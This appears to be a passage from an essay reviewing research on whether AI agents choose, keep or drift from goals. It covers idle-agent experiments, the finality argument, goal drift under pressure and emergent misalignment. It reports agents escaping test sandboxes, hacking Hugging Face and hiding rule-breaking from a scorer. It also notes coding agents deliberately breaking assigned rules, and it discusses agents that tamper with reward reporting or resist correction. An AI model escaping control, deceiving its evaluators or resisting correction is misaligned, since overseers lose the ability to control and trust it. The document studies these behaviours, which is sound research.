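Researchers can also give an agent no task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each, for 18 runs of ten cycles each. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the program restarted it with that note and its earlier messages. The model could store memories and write to a human operator, but it could not act on the outside world.

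Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

- **Projects (seven runs).** One agent invented a method for finding routes, based on ants that leave "negative pheromones" on bad paths. It wrote a simulation, which it had no means of running, and then looked for bugs in the code.
- **Experiments on itself (four runs).** One agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and got it wrong.
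- **Philosophy about its own nature (seven runs).** One agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank, and applied it to its own identity.

Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation is that the models learned from text written by people, and he does not claim that they are self-aware. People have written a lot about machines that wonder what they are, so it is not surprising that a language model writes similar things. But text alone probably doesn't explain why the runs divided so neatly by model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. These models must have been trained on much of the same text, so the companies' later training probably accounts for some of the difference.

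The instructions may have mattered too. Each model read that it had no external task, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. When one agent asked about its purpose, the operator confirmed that it was there to explore without guidance, which is still a task, though a broad one.

Cloos and colleagues gave their agents a body and more time. They put 13 copies of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, for thirty hours each. The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled with the rock and spelled out names in cubes. One drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive hourly sessions, checking its list each time to avoid repeating a shape. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, then reviewed what had happened, decided the catches had not been real, and cancelled the record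 before trying again under stricter rules.

This is the most impressive case so far of agents setting goals and holding themselves to them. The juggler had nothing obvious to gain from being strict. The agents also learned from what they did, and because of the notes they had kept, they generally did better than newcomers when the researchers later gave them tasks on the island.

Still, the researchers had told the agents that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. We can't tell from the 13 main runs whether the agents' behavior came from the model's own tendencies or from this description, though Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without it. The agents did choose the particular games, since nobody suggested bowling or juggling.

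Agents given less encouragement did much less in *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026). The study gave ten models, mostly small or older ones, the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. In 1,800 runs, the agents received open instructions such as "Do what you want." They read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. Only 18.7% of the runs produced a document or a task the agent had set itself. When agents were explicitly told to write a summary, 86% of runs produced something.

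Left without a task, most of these agents would go back over existing material instead of starting something new. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. It had no way to message anyone, so some of the apparent idleness may have occurred because the agent couldn't ask what to do.

The models also varied widely. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B did so in 90% of its runs, although much of this was boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both this study and Szeider's. It investigated itself in all three of Szeider's runs, but here it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped, and it produced something in only 32% of its runs. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because Kozachek and Srivastava did not count philosophical musing as producing something. Even so, Claude's behavior depended so heavily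 on its surroundings that it is hard to believe it had a settled aim.

An AI agent that keeps acting without a task may just be continuing the pattern of its earlier steps, so its activity doesn't necessarily mean that it has chosen a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested models by replacing the text of the task with "xxxx" while leaving the record of earlier steps in place. The models could ask what they were supposed to do, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept acting in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science lab and 94.6% in an online shop.

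### What counts as having a goal?

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about whether the agents had goals. On a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict what it will do. By that standard, the island agent did have the goal of juggling, at least for an hour. Others also require something inside the system that represents the goal and guides its actions.

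Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for examining an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. An agent may have a goal but fail to achieve it because it isn't capable enough. An agent may also act as if it had a different goal when that is useful, like an employee who works hard only while the manager is watching.

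Researchers tested whether a small OpenAI model could find its way through mazes described in text. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a maze, which changes how the maze looks but not how hard it is. This suggests the model was responding to the task itself rather than to incidental features of the layout.

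They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. This behaviour fits two explanations. The model may have had a weak goal of collecting keys, or it may have learned from descriptions of games that keys usually matter.

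The researchers trained small programs called probes to read information from the numbers the model computes as it works. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence that the model was pursuing a goal than its success rate alone, because a wrong turn that makes sense on the model's map suggests an error in the map rather than the absence of a goal.

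But the researchers had given the model that goal. To show that a system had set its own terminal goal, they would need to find that it pursued something nobody had asked for, that it pursued this for its own sake, and that it chose the goal through its own assessment. There is some evidence that the island agents pursued things nobody had asked for, but none of these experiments shows that an agent arrived at a terminal goal by assessing what was worth pursuing.

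### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents escaped from isolated environments where OpenAI was training or testing them, and many of them hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share their work, though nobody had told them to. According to an essay in Social Europe, the agents had found a way to solve their test problems that broke the rules. They wrongly believed that a scorer would check their methods, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and to hide what they had done.

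The essay argues that this shows the agents were not acting for themselves, though some people took it as a sign that they had started to. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and its simple test for agency is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. At least 30% of the test problems were impossible to solve as instructed, yet the agents kept trying to complete them. According to the essay, real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks or broken out to be free.

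People also carry out absurd orders, but the author argues that they have to overcome something to do so, such as their own judgement or discomfort, whereas these systems have no ends that could conflict with their orders. A few agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical, but the same models took part in other runs, which the author puts down to random variation. Some agents also ended their own runs to help the rest. The author explains this by their training to cooperate, and thinks the word "sacrifice" merely reflects the human-like language that developers designed them to use.

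I think the author is right that the break-in is poor evidence of self-chosen ends. It was a drastic means to an end, like the deletion Amazon's Kiro used to fix its defect. But two of the arguments are weak. An agent can have ends of its own without wanting to be free. If the plant-database agent cared only about the dictionary, it would have no reason to leave the institute unless leaving helped with the dictionary. And inconsistent refusals don't prove that the agents had no values, since people also stand firm one day and give in the next. It would be more informative to know whether the agents refused more often when the harm was more obvious. If they did, they were at least responding to a reason.

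The agents probably weren't simply pursuing the goal their makers had assigned either. They were supposed to solve the problems as instructed, and an agent that breaks the instructions and hides it is not doing that. Getting a good score is a much better description of their goal. The author reports that earlier training had reinforced the agents' hacking and coordination, and it could have made them care more about scores in the same way, without anyone at OpenAI wanting this. The agents may therefore have had a goal that no person gave them. But they would have got it from their training, and there is no evidence in this account that any of them considered whether a good score was worth having.

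## Would a rational agent change its terminal goal?

Suppose the plant-database agent gains access to its own program and finds the part that makes it value the dying language. It could edit that part to make itself value seed catalogues instead, or to be perfectly satisfied whatever happened. Many writers on AI risk think a rational agent would leave that part alone. If they are right, training or chance might give an agent a new terminal goal, but the agent would normally have no good reason to give itself one.

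### The finality argument

Bostrom observes that an agent is more likely to work towards its present terminal goals in the future if it still has them then. It therefore has a reason now to prevent changes to them, and he calls this kind of stability "goal-content integrity". Totschnig uses the name "finality argument" for a stronger version, which concludes that a rational agent never changes its terminal goal at all:

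1. A rational agent has a terminal goal and judges every possible action by how well it would serve that goal.
2. Changing the terminal goal is a possible action, so the agent judges it in the same way.
3. In the future, the agent will work towards whatever goal it has then.
4. So if it changed its terminal goal now, its present goal would be less likely to be achieved.
5. So a rational agent will not change its terminal goal.

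The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an agent should drop as soon as they stop being useful. Step 4 also assumes that serving a goal means making its achievement more likely. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an explicit account of what promoting a goal means, and that raising its probability is only one candidate.

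Bostrom thinks a software agent has even more reason to keep its goals than to survive. If an engineer deletes a program that makes paper clips but leaves an exact copy running, the copy will still make them. If the program survives but its goal changes, it will probably stop making paper clips.

He doesn't think the reason to keep a goal always wins, however. He allows four kinds of exception:

- **Signalling.** Others may deal only with an agent whose goals make it trustworthy, which is why Bostrom's trading agent might make it a terminal goal to keep its word.
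- **Other people's preferences.** An agent that wants its owner to be happy might take up the love of orchids that he wishes it had.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may have the terminal goal of becoming someone who acts from compassion.
- **Storage costs.** Part of a utility function may take up a lot of memory and almost never make a difference. A paper-clip maker with ten thousand rules for grading clips made on the Moon might delete them.

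In a footnote, Bostrom adds a stranger case, in which an agent may judge an action partly by what it would be evidence of. If such an agent believed that similar agents existed elsewhere in the universe, it might adopt the goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they were doing the same. But he points out that it could get the same result by always acting as if it had that goal. Pretending would work less well in the trading case if the agent's partners could inspect its program.

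In all these cases the agent judges the change by the goals it has before the change. The exceptions are therefore compatible with the first four steps, but they show that step 5 follows only if nothing outweighs the loss to the agent's present goal.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent chooses both an ordinary action at each step and the utility function it will have at the next step. They imagine an agent whose designer wants it to win at chess through a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, one that gives the highest possible score to everything. The question is whether it would use the bug.

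Whether a rational agent would change its terminal goal depends on how it values its future. In an invented example, a paper-clip maker will run for ten days. It can make at most 100 clips a day, and its daily utility is the share of that maximum it makes. It normally makes 80, so it scores 0.8. On the first morning, it can keep this goal or adopt a trivial one that scores 1 every day whatever happens. It makes 80 clips that day in either case. If it adopts the trivial goal, it has no reason to make any more after the first day, so suppose it stops.

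If the agent judges the future by its *present* goal and foresees how changing that goal would affect its behaviour, keeping the goal is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8. Changing it is worth 0.8 for the first day and nothing for the other nine.

If it judges each day by the goal it will have *by then*, keeping the goal is still worth 8, but changing it is worth 10 × 1 = 10. (In the model, the new goal already applies to the first day's work.)

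If the agent judges by its present goal but *ignores* how the change would affect its behaviour, it expects to keep making 80 clips a day either way, so both options are worth 8.

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Adopt the trivial goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change ("realistic") | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps its goal |
| By the goal it will have ("hedonistic") | 8 | 10 | Changes its goal |
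| By its present goal, ignoring the change ("ignorant") | 8 | 8 | Could do either |

The names in the table come from Everitt and colleagues. Their agents run forever and give less weight to later utility. If each day counts for nine-tenths as much as the day before, an endless run gives the same totals, since 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8.

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent can't do better than adopt the trivial goal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, but the new version will serve the original goal as well as the old one would have. Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changed itself only if it expected a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent won't make harmful changes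 to itself even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

So the finality argument must assume not only that an agent has a goal, but also that it judges the future by its present goal and foresees how changing that goal would affect its behaviour. All three paper-clip makers start with the same utility function, but only one clearly keeps it.

A defender of the argument could say that the hedonistic agent never had paper clips as its terminal goal, because it wanted a high score all along and still does. This description is reasonable, but it makes the finality argument true by making it less useful. An engineer who had written a utility function about paper clips would still see production stop on the second day.

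An agent that keeps its goal may still not do what its designers want. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its wins. Similarly, the paper-clip maker could keep its goal and feed itself false production figures. A realistic agent will also resist its designers if they try to correct a wrong goal they gave it.

The proof about realistic agents excludes several of Bostrom's exceptions by assumption. It assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to a change in the agent's goal, which excludes signalling and other people's preferences about that goal. It also assumes that the agent's utility doesn't depend on which goals it has, which excludes a wish to become compassionate.

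The exclusions matter. Suppose a steel supplier will sell its best steel only to an agent that has the terminal goal of paying its debts. With that steel and that goal, the paper-clip maker could make 90 clips a day from the second day on, even after spending some time on its accounts. Judged by its present goal, the change is worth 0.8 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.9, which is more than 8. A realistic agent would therefore add the new goal in order to make more paper clips.

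### When the goal stops making sense

Totschnig thinks the finality argument is wrong, but he doesn't rely on the two most obvious objections. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate aims, for example by giving up a political cause for their family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with competing motives, so they never had a single terminal goal to change. The second objection is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal looks stupid. Defenders reply that this is a human reaction, and that a machine might see the same behaviour as consistency. Totschnig finds both replies fairly plausible, though he thinks competing motives explain only some of the changes people make.

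One objection is to the assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it believes, so the goal may come to mean something different as the agent learns. This may be true even of a goal about paper clips. Steve Petersen asks whether an object would count as a paper clip if there were no paper left to clip.

Totschnig thinks more precise definitions don't solve the problem. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and physicists define those in further terms that depend on their theories. Scientists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston. Someone given an old instruction to collect phlogiston would have to choose between taking it literally, which would make it impossible to follow, and working out what its author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.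 Judges face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same difficulty in terms of decision theory. An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions with a model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. Its goal, or utility function, may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. The agent must resolve this ontological crisis before it can plan towards the goal, and de Blanc argues that such agents need a well-defined procedure for doing so.

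Suppose the plant-database agent has been scoring its work by how much of "the language" it has recorded. It then discovers that the eleven speakers have been mixing two languages, one for the home and one for the market. It could record both, record only the one that supplied the old plant names, or decide that it cared about the mixture. Its old utility function doesn't score any of these options, because it has no entry for two languages.

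The finality argument is that an agent should avoid whatever makes its present goal less likely to be achieved. It doesn't help here because the present goal isn't definite enough to make one option worse than another. Bostrom recognises that an agent may need to transpose its goal into a new ontology, but he treats how to ensure this goes well as an open question. The agent could look for the closest translation, but it would need a standard of closeness, which the old goal may not supply.

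Defenders can reply that the goal stays the same in name, since the agent still wants to record the language. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a very intelligent machine will come to see the world, so keeping the same name gives people little control over what the machine does. He therefore counts reinterpreting a goal as one way an agent can determine its own goal.

This treats some reinterpretations as choices of a new goal when they are not. A woman who wants to protect whales, and then learns that they are mammals and not fish, still wants to protect the same animals. She has learned something about her goal without choosing a new one. The agent with two languages has more freedom, because its old goal doesn't settle what it should do next. Even so, it is filling a gap in its goal, not rejecting a goal it understands.

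### Does a terminal goal need a justification?

Totschnig's other main objection is about whether a goal seems valid to the agent. A machine with a general understanding of the world, including its own history, would understand what goals are. He thinks it would also know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value or principle. It would therefore ask which value supports the goal its makers gave it, and would drop the goal if it found none.

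The machine's new goal would depend on where it thought values came from, which might be the objective world, its own reason, its evolution or its own will. Totschnig argues that on any of these views, we should expect the machine to change its original goal once it found values there. He concludes that fears of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips are unfounded, and so are hopes of keeping a very intelligent machine under human control.

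A problem with the objection is that if the machine makes paper clips only because they serve a value, then making paper clips was an instrumental goal. The machine pursues the value for its own sake, so the finality argument applies to the value. Dennis raises a version of this problem when she imagines a hierarchy of utility functions in which higher ones select and replace lower ones. The function at the top still works as a fixed final goal.

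Totschnig could reply that the machine may question its highest value too. But then it has to judge that value by something, and the chain of justifications must end, go in a circle or go on for ever. The man in Hume's example can give no further reason for hating pain, but he still avoids it. The mother in Frankfurt's example loves her child without first establishing that the child deserves her love. If people can pursue some things without a justification, a machine presumably can too.

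The machine could also understand justification without caring about it. An anthropologist can explain exactly which acts a religion forbids and why its followers obey, and still eat pork for lunch. A machine could likewise write an excellent essay on why paper clips don't matter and then return to making them. Bostrom allows for this by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if moral facts would motivate any fully rational being that understood them, a machine could have this skill while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. (This is part of his defence of the orthogonality thesis.)

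Totschnig's argument shows only that a machine *might* reconsider its goal because the goal seemed unjustified, though he calls the argument incontrovertible. To do so, the machine must be disposed to act only on goals it can justify, as Korsgaard's lawyer is when she asks whether usefulness gives her a reason. Engineers might build in this disposition, or training might produce it, but a general understanding of the world doesn't guarantee it.

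### The timing problem

Another objection applies even to an agent that understands its goal perfectly and never asks for a justification. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning its goal, because means-rationality only requires it to take the means to goals it currently has, and it no longer has that one.

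In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all day on Monday and doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she no longer wants a blue wall, so she leaves it half finished. She works towards the goal for as long as she has it, so it's hard to find a time at which she has a goal and fails to do what it requires.

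Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, so pressing the button would have been rational for Marian. They deny only that she had to press it to be rational.

The most natural objection is that she went wrong on Monday, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew she wouldn't finish it unless she kept wanting it. Throwing away her goal seems as irrational as throwing away Tuesday's paint while she still meant to use it.

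They reply that a goal is different from paint. Without the paint, Marian would wake up on Tuesday with a goal she couldn't reach. If she gives up the goal instead, the wall still won't be blue, but she won't have failed, because a blue wall will no longer be her goal.

This reply is clever, but it depends on treating irrationality as a failure that happens when the goal goes unmet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. By that definition, she can be irrational before she fails to reach her goal. A man who intends to bake a cake tomorrow, and knows the shops will be shut then, is irrational as soon as he refuses to buy flour today, even if he dies that night and never has the chance to fail.

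The timing argument is still partly right, and a distinction from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* helps show where. On the wide-scope view, rationality forbids the combination of intending an end, believing that a certain means is necessary, and not intending the means. An agent can resolve this conflict by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief. Some philosophers object that these don't seem equally rational, since giving up a belief just to escape the conflict looks worse than the other two. But few would say that dropping an end is always irrational.

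The timing argument works well if Marian simply changes her mind on Monday evening, because she drops the end at once and never has the forbidden combination. It works much less well if she still intends to have a blue wall, knows that only the button will get her one, and decides not to press it, because she then has the combination until the goal disappears overnight.

The chess agent with the bug is more like the second Marian. It still has its original goal while deciding whether to type the command, and typing the command would remove that goal. If it cares about winning games and knows what the command will do, it has a means-rational reason not to type it.

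The result may also depend on what makes the rule apply. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks instrumental requirements come from what an agent is intentionally doing, not from what it merely intends, as Brunero explains in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. Marian is already painting the wall on Monday, so the rule would apply to her. It might not apply to someone who only plans to start next week, though Brunero thinks Tenenbaum's theory is too narrow.

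Other critics say that Southan, Ward and Semler have an odd idea of a goal. If Marian doesn't mind losing her goal, these critics say, she never really had it. In Frankfurt's terms, she had only an idle wish and didn't care about the wall.

Southan and his co-authors answer that a terminal goal is simply one that an agent doesn't pursue for the sake of another goal. Bostrom's argument is supposed to cover any superintelligent agent, however strange, so it can't assume that the agent cares about its goals the way people do. This is a good reply, because if defenders include resistance to change in the definition of a terminal goal, agents will trivially resist changing their terminal goals. The resistance then comes from the kind of goal they have, and instrumental rationality alone doesn't explain it.

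### What an agent will probably do

Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality *permits* advanced AI systems to abandon their goals, but they don't predict that the systems will. They accept that an agent might keep its goals for other reasons. For example, if engineers build an agent that judges its whole future by its present goal, it will avoid the trivial goal because 8 is more than 0.8, whether or not philosophers would call choosing the trivial goal irrational.

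Even if rationality required every agent to keep its terminal goal, real agents might not be rational enough to do so. Dennis points out that the finality argument assumes an agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. No agent can, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. So an agent may change its goal by accident, even if it would never choose an action it believed would change it. Limited time and memory add to the risk, since the agent may have to take the first option that looks good enough.

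Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and how. They recognise that in a more realistic theory, the agent would learn this.

Some goals also give an agent little reason to keep them once they are achieved. Dennis notes that in several branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that an agent either has or hasn't brought about, so a program might want *enough* paper clips rather than as many as possible. Once it has made them and nothing threatens the pile, it loses nothing by dropping the goal. The plant-database agent might also be free to move on after finishing its dictionary, unless it also wanted to keep the dictionary up to date.

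An agent that does want to protect its goal may still take risks with it. Suppose the paper-clip maker can install an update on the first day that raises its output from 80 clips to 100 from the second day on. There is a 5% chance that the update will damage its goal and stop production. Judged by its present goal, the update is worth:

0.8 + (0.95 × 9 × 1) = 9.35

That is more than the 8 it would get without the update, so the agent should accept the risk. It should accept any risk below 20%, the point at which the two options are equal. An agent can therefore value its future entirely by its present goal and still knowingly risk losing that goal. If an agent accepted ten updates, each with an independent 5% risk, its goal would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of surviving them all.

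## Do the goals of trained systems stay stable?

An engineer could check whether the paper-clip maker's goal had changed by comparing its written utility function with the previous day's. A language model has no written utility function, and nobody can simply read its goals off its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have to infer its goals from what it does, or from questionnaires like the one in *Utility Engineering*.

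A model's goals also depend on its context, the text it receives as input. Natangelo (2025) points out in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that language models keep nothing from one call to the next. The program running the model has to resend the conversation each time, and most of what people call the model's memory is stored notes that the program adds back to the text. If the plant-database agent ran on a language model, its interest in the dictionary would have to come from its weights, its notes and history, or both.

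It could therefore lose that interest in three ways:

- **Drift within a task.** Its log fills up with database chores, and it carries on with chores without ever deciding to drop the dictionary. Its weights stay the same.
- **Training.** The institute adjusts its weights, and afterwards it no longer cares about the language.
- **Reflection.** It thinks about what it values, concludes that the dictionary doesn't fit, and drops it for that reason.

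Totschnig and the defenders of the finality argument disagree about reflection. Drift and training are easier to study than reflection because a researcher can control what is in the log or the training data.

### Drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a fund's shares in a simulation where each step was a quarter of trading. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context, gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. One group of shares suited each goal, so money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other. The model then received news stories about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no message directly ordered it to change its goal.

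The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent put into the right group with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If an agent invested 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative result counted as zero.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the agents drifted a lot over 30 quarters. Those with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", the drift almost disappeared. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. A human manager might also start buying cleaner shares if investors kept asking for them.

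In a further experiment, Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. The agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make money until the fund reached a certain value, then notice this and switch. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and all of them drifted more after a longer money-making phase. GPT-4o mini was already drifting after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly even after 64, by which time its context held over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

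The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. They may instead have come to value money for its own sake, since Kate's surgery also began as a means, but two other tests count against that. When the researchers replaced the money-making phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, agents did worse the more strings they had seen, which valuing money would not explain.

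Asking the agents what their goals are doesn't settle whether those goals changed. In the hardest version of the test, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal at the end that differed from its assigned one, but the history that led it to hold the wrong shares could also have led it to give that answer.

### Newer models

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with a more explicit prompt and newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 quarters, only GPT-4o mini, the one model carried over from the original test, drifted by more than a trivial amount.

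The researchers then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 quarters. This time they scored what the fund held at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right shares − wrong shares) / total budget

A fund with 70% of its budget in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3. An agent could bring the score back to zero by selling the wrong shares.

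Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally made the inherited drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money correctly, but didn't sell the old shares. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the pressure test only when the prompt made clear that its budget included shares the fund already held.

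In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Qwen3 had drifted if judged by the new instruction, but it was one of the steadiest agents in the test if judged by its original goal.

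Models from 2026 have also done well on long tasks without such pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from written specifications, which typically took hours and around a thousand model calls. They divided each run into quarters, sampled the agent's operations, and had a language model judge whether each one still served the task. Over full runs, 100% of GPT-6 Astra's sampled operations were judged to do so, compared with 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and reached 96.2% in the last, whereas a gradual loss of its goal should have made it do worst at the end. Many of its lapses broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when it was supposed to be planning.

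Bai and colleagues also measured how closely the agents followed their original plans. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter, but its work still served the game 100% of the time. It changed its plan while keeping its goal, as a cautious Tileworld agent does when it keeps replanning its route to a hole.

Agents may also stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents continue until they have actually completed a stated number of items, and finds that large counts remain difficult even for stronger frontier agents. Suppose the plant-database agent has to check 500 entries and stops at 430. If it knows that 70 entries remain, it has given up the goal too early. If it wrongly believes it has finished, it has not broken Cohen and Levesque's rule for a persistent goal, which lets an agent stop once it believes it has succeeded.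 The count alone doesn't show which happened. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes more generally that testers still have no standard criterion for goal drift, which is hard to separate from acceptable adaptation.

### When an instruction meets a trained preference

An agent may depart from its instructions because they conflict with something it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, followed by twelve programming tasks. For example, the rule might require the agent to pass on users' records without anonymising them, because the data would then be more useful. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice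 about a legal investigation.

GPT-5 mini followed the rule to keep records raw when there were no comments against it, but almost always broke it when there were comments objecting on privacy grounds. It rarely broke the opposite rule, to anonymise them, even when there were comments in favour of more useful data. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite asymmetry and stopped anonymising records when there were complaints in the comments that accuracy was suffering.

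In another pair of experiments, the rule told agents to skip a security check to save time. With comments urging security, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run by step 9. A second model, used to detect only deliberate violations, found them in no runs at the start and in every run by step 9. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the agent's messages showed that it planned to break the rule. The agent may have been right to take some of the comments seriously, as a human programmer would probably ask about a legal notice before passing on raw data. The study covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and its rules were somewhat artificial because the researchers needed clear yes-or-no results.

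People gave the agents their goals in all of these experiments, so the evidence about self-chosen goals is indirect, and it is mixed. An assigned goal usually stays in the system prompt at every step, whereas a goal like juggling on the simulated island may be recorded only in the agent's notes and history. Menon and colleagues found that a bad history can make even a good model drift from its goal. But an agent would presumably choose a goal that suited its trained preferences, and GPT-5 mini kept to such rules much better than to others. The plant-database agent might therefore resist a colleague who argued for seed catalogues, yet lose track of the dictionary after months of correcting orchid entries.

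### What narrow training can change

Further training changes a model's weights, and the effects can spread well beyond the subject of the training. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little more on a narrow set of examples such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. This is called *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced this effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate honesty test also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

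The researchers then tried steering, which adjusts the numbers a model computes while it writes an answer. They used a pattern associated with honesty that they had found in the original model. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, both higher than before the bad training. This suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's way of representing honesty. But the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time with the first version and 20.8% with the second, so steering did not fully restore its earlier behaviour.

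The effect is also uneven, and some of the unevenness seems to come from the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity on the test questions to predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to different questions would be after the narrow training. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, which may help explain why training on one subject affects answers about others.

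It is less clear how deep the change goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in response length in the training data. After evening these out, they could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. They found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, and suggest that some of the reported change may reflect the data and the tests rather than a lasting change in the model.

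*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether changing how a model represents itself can prevent or reverse misalignment. The experiments used two models, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as the narrow training data. How a model represents itself may therefore affect how far a narrow lesson spreads.

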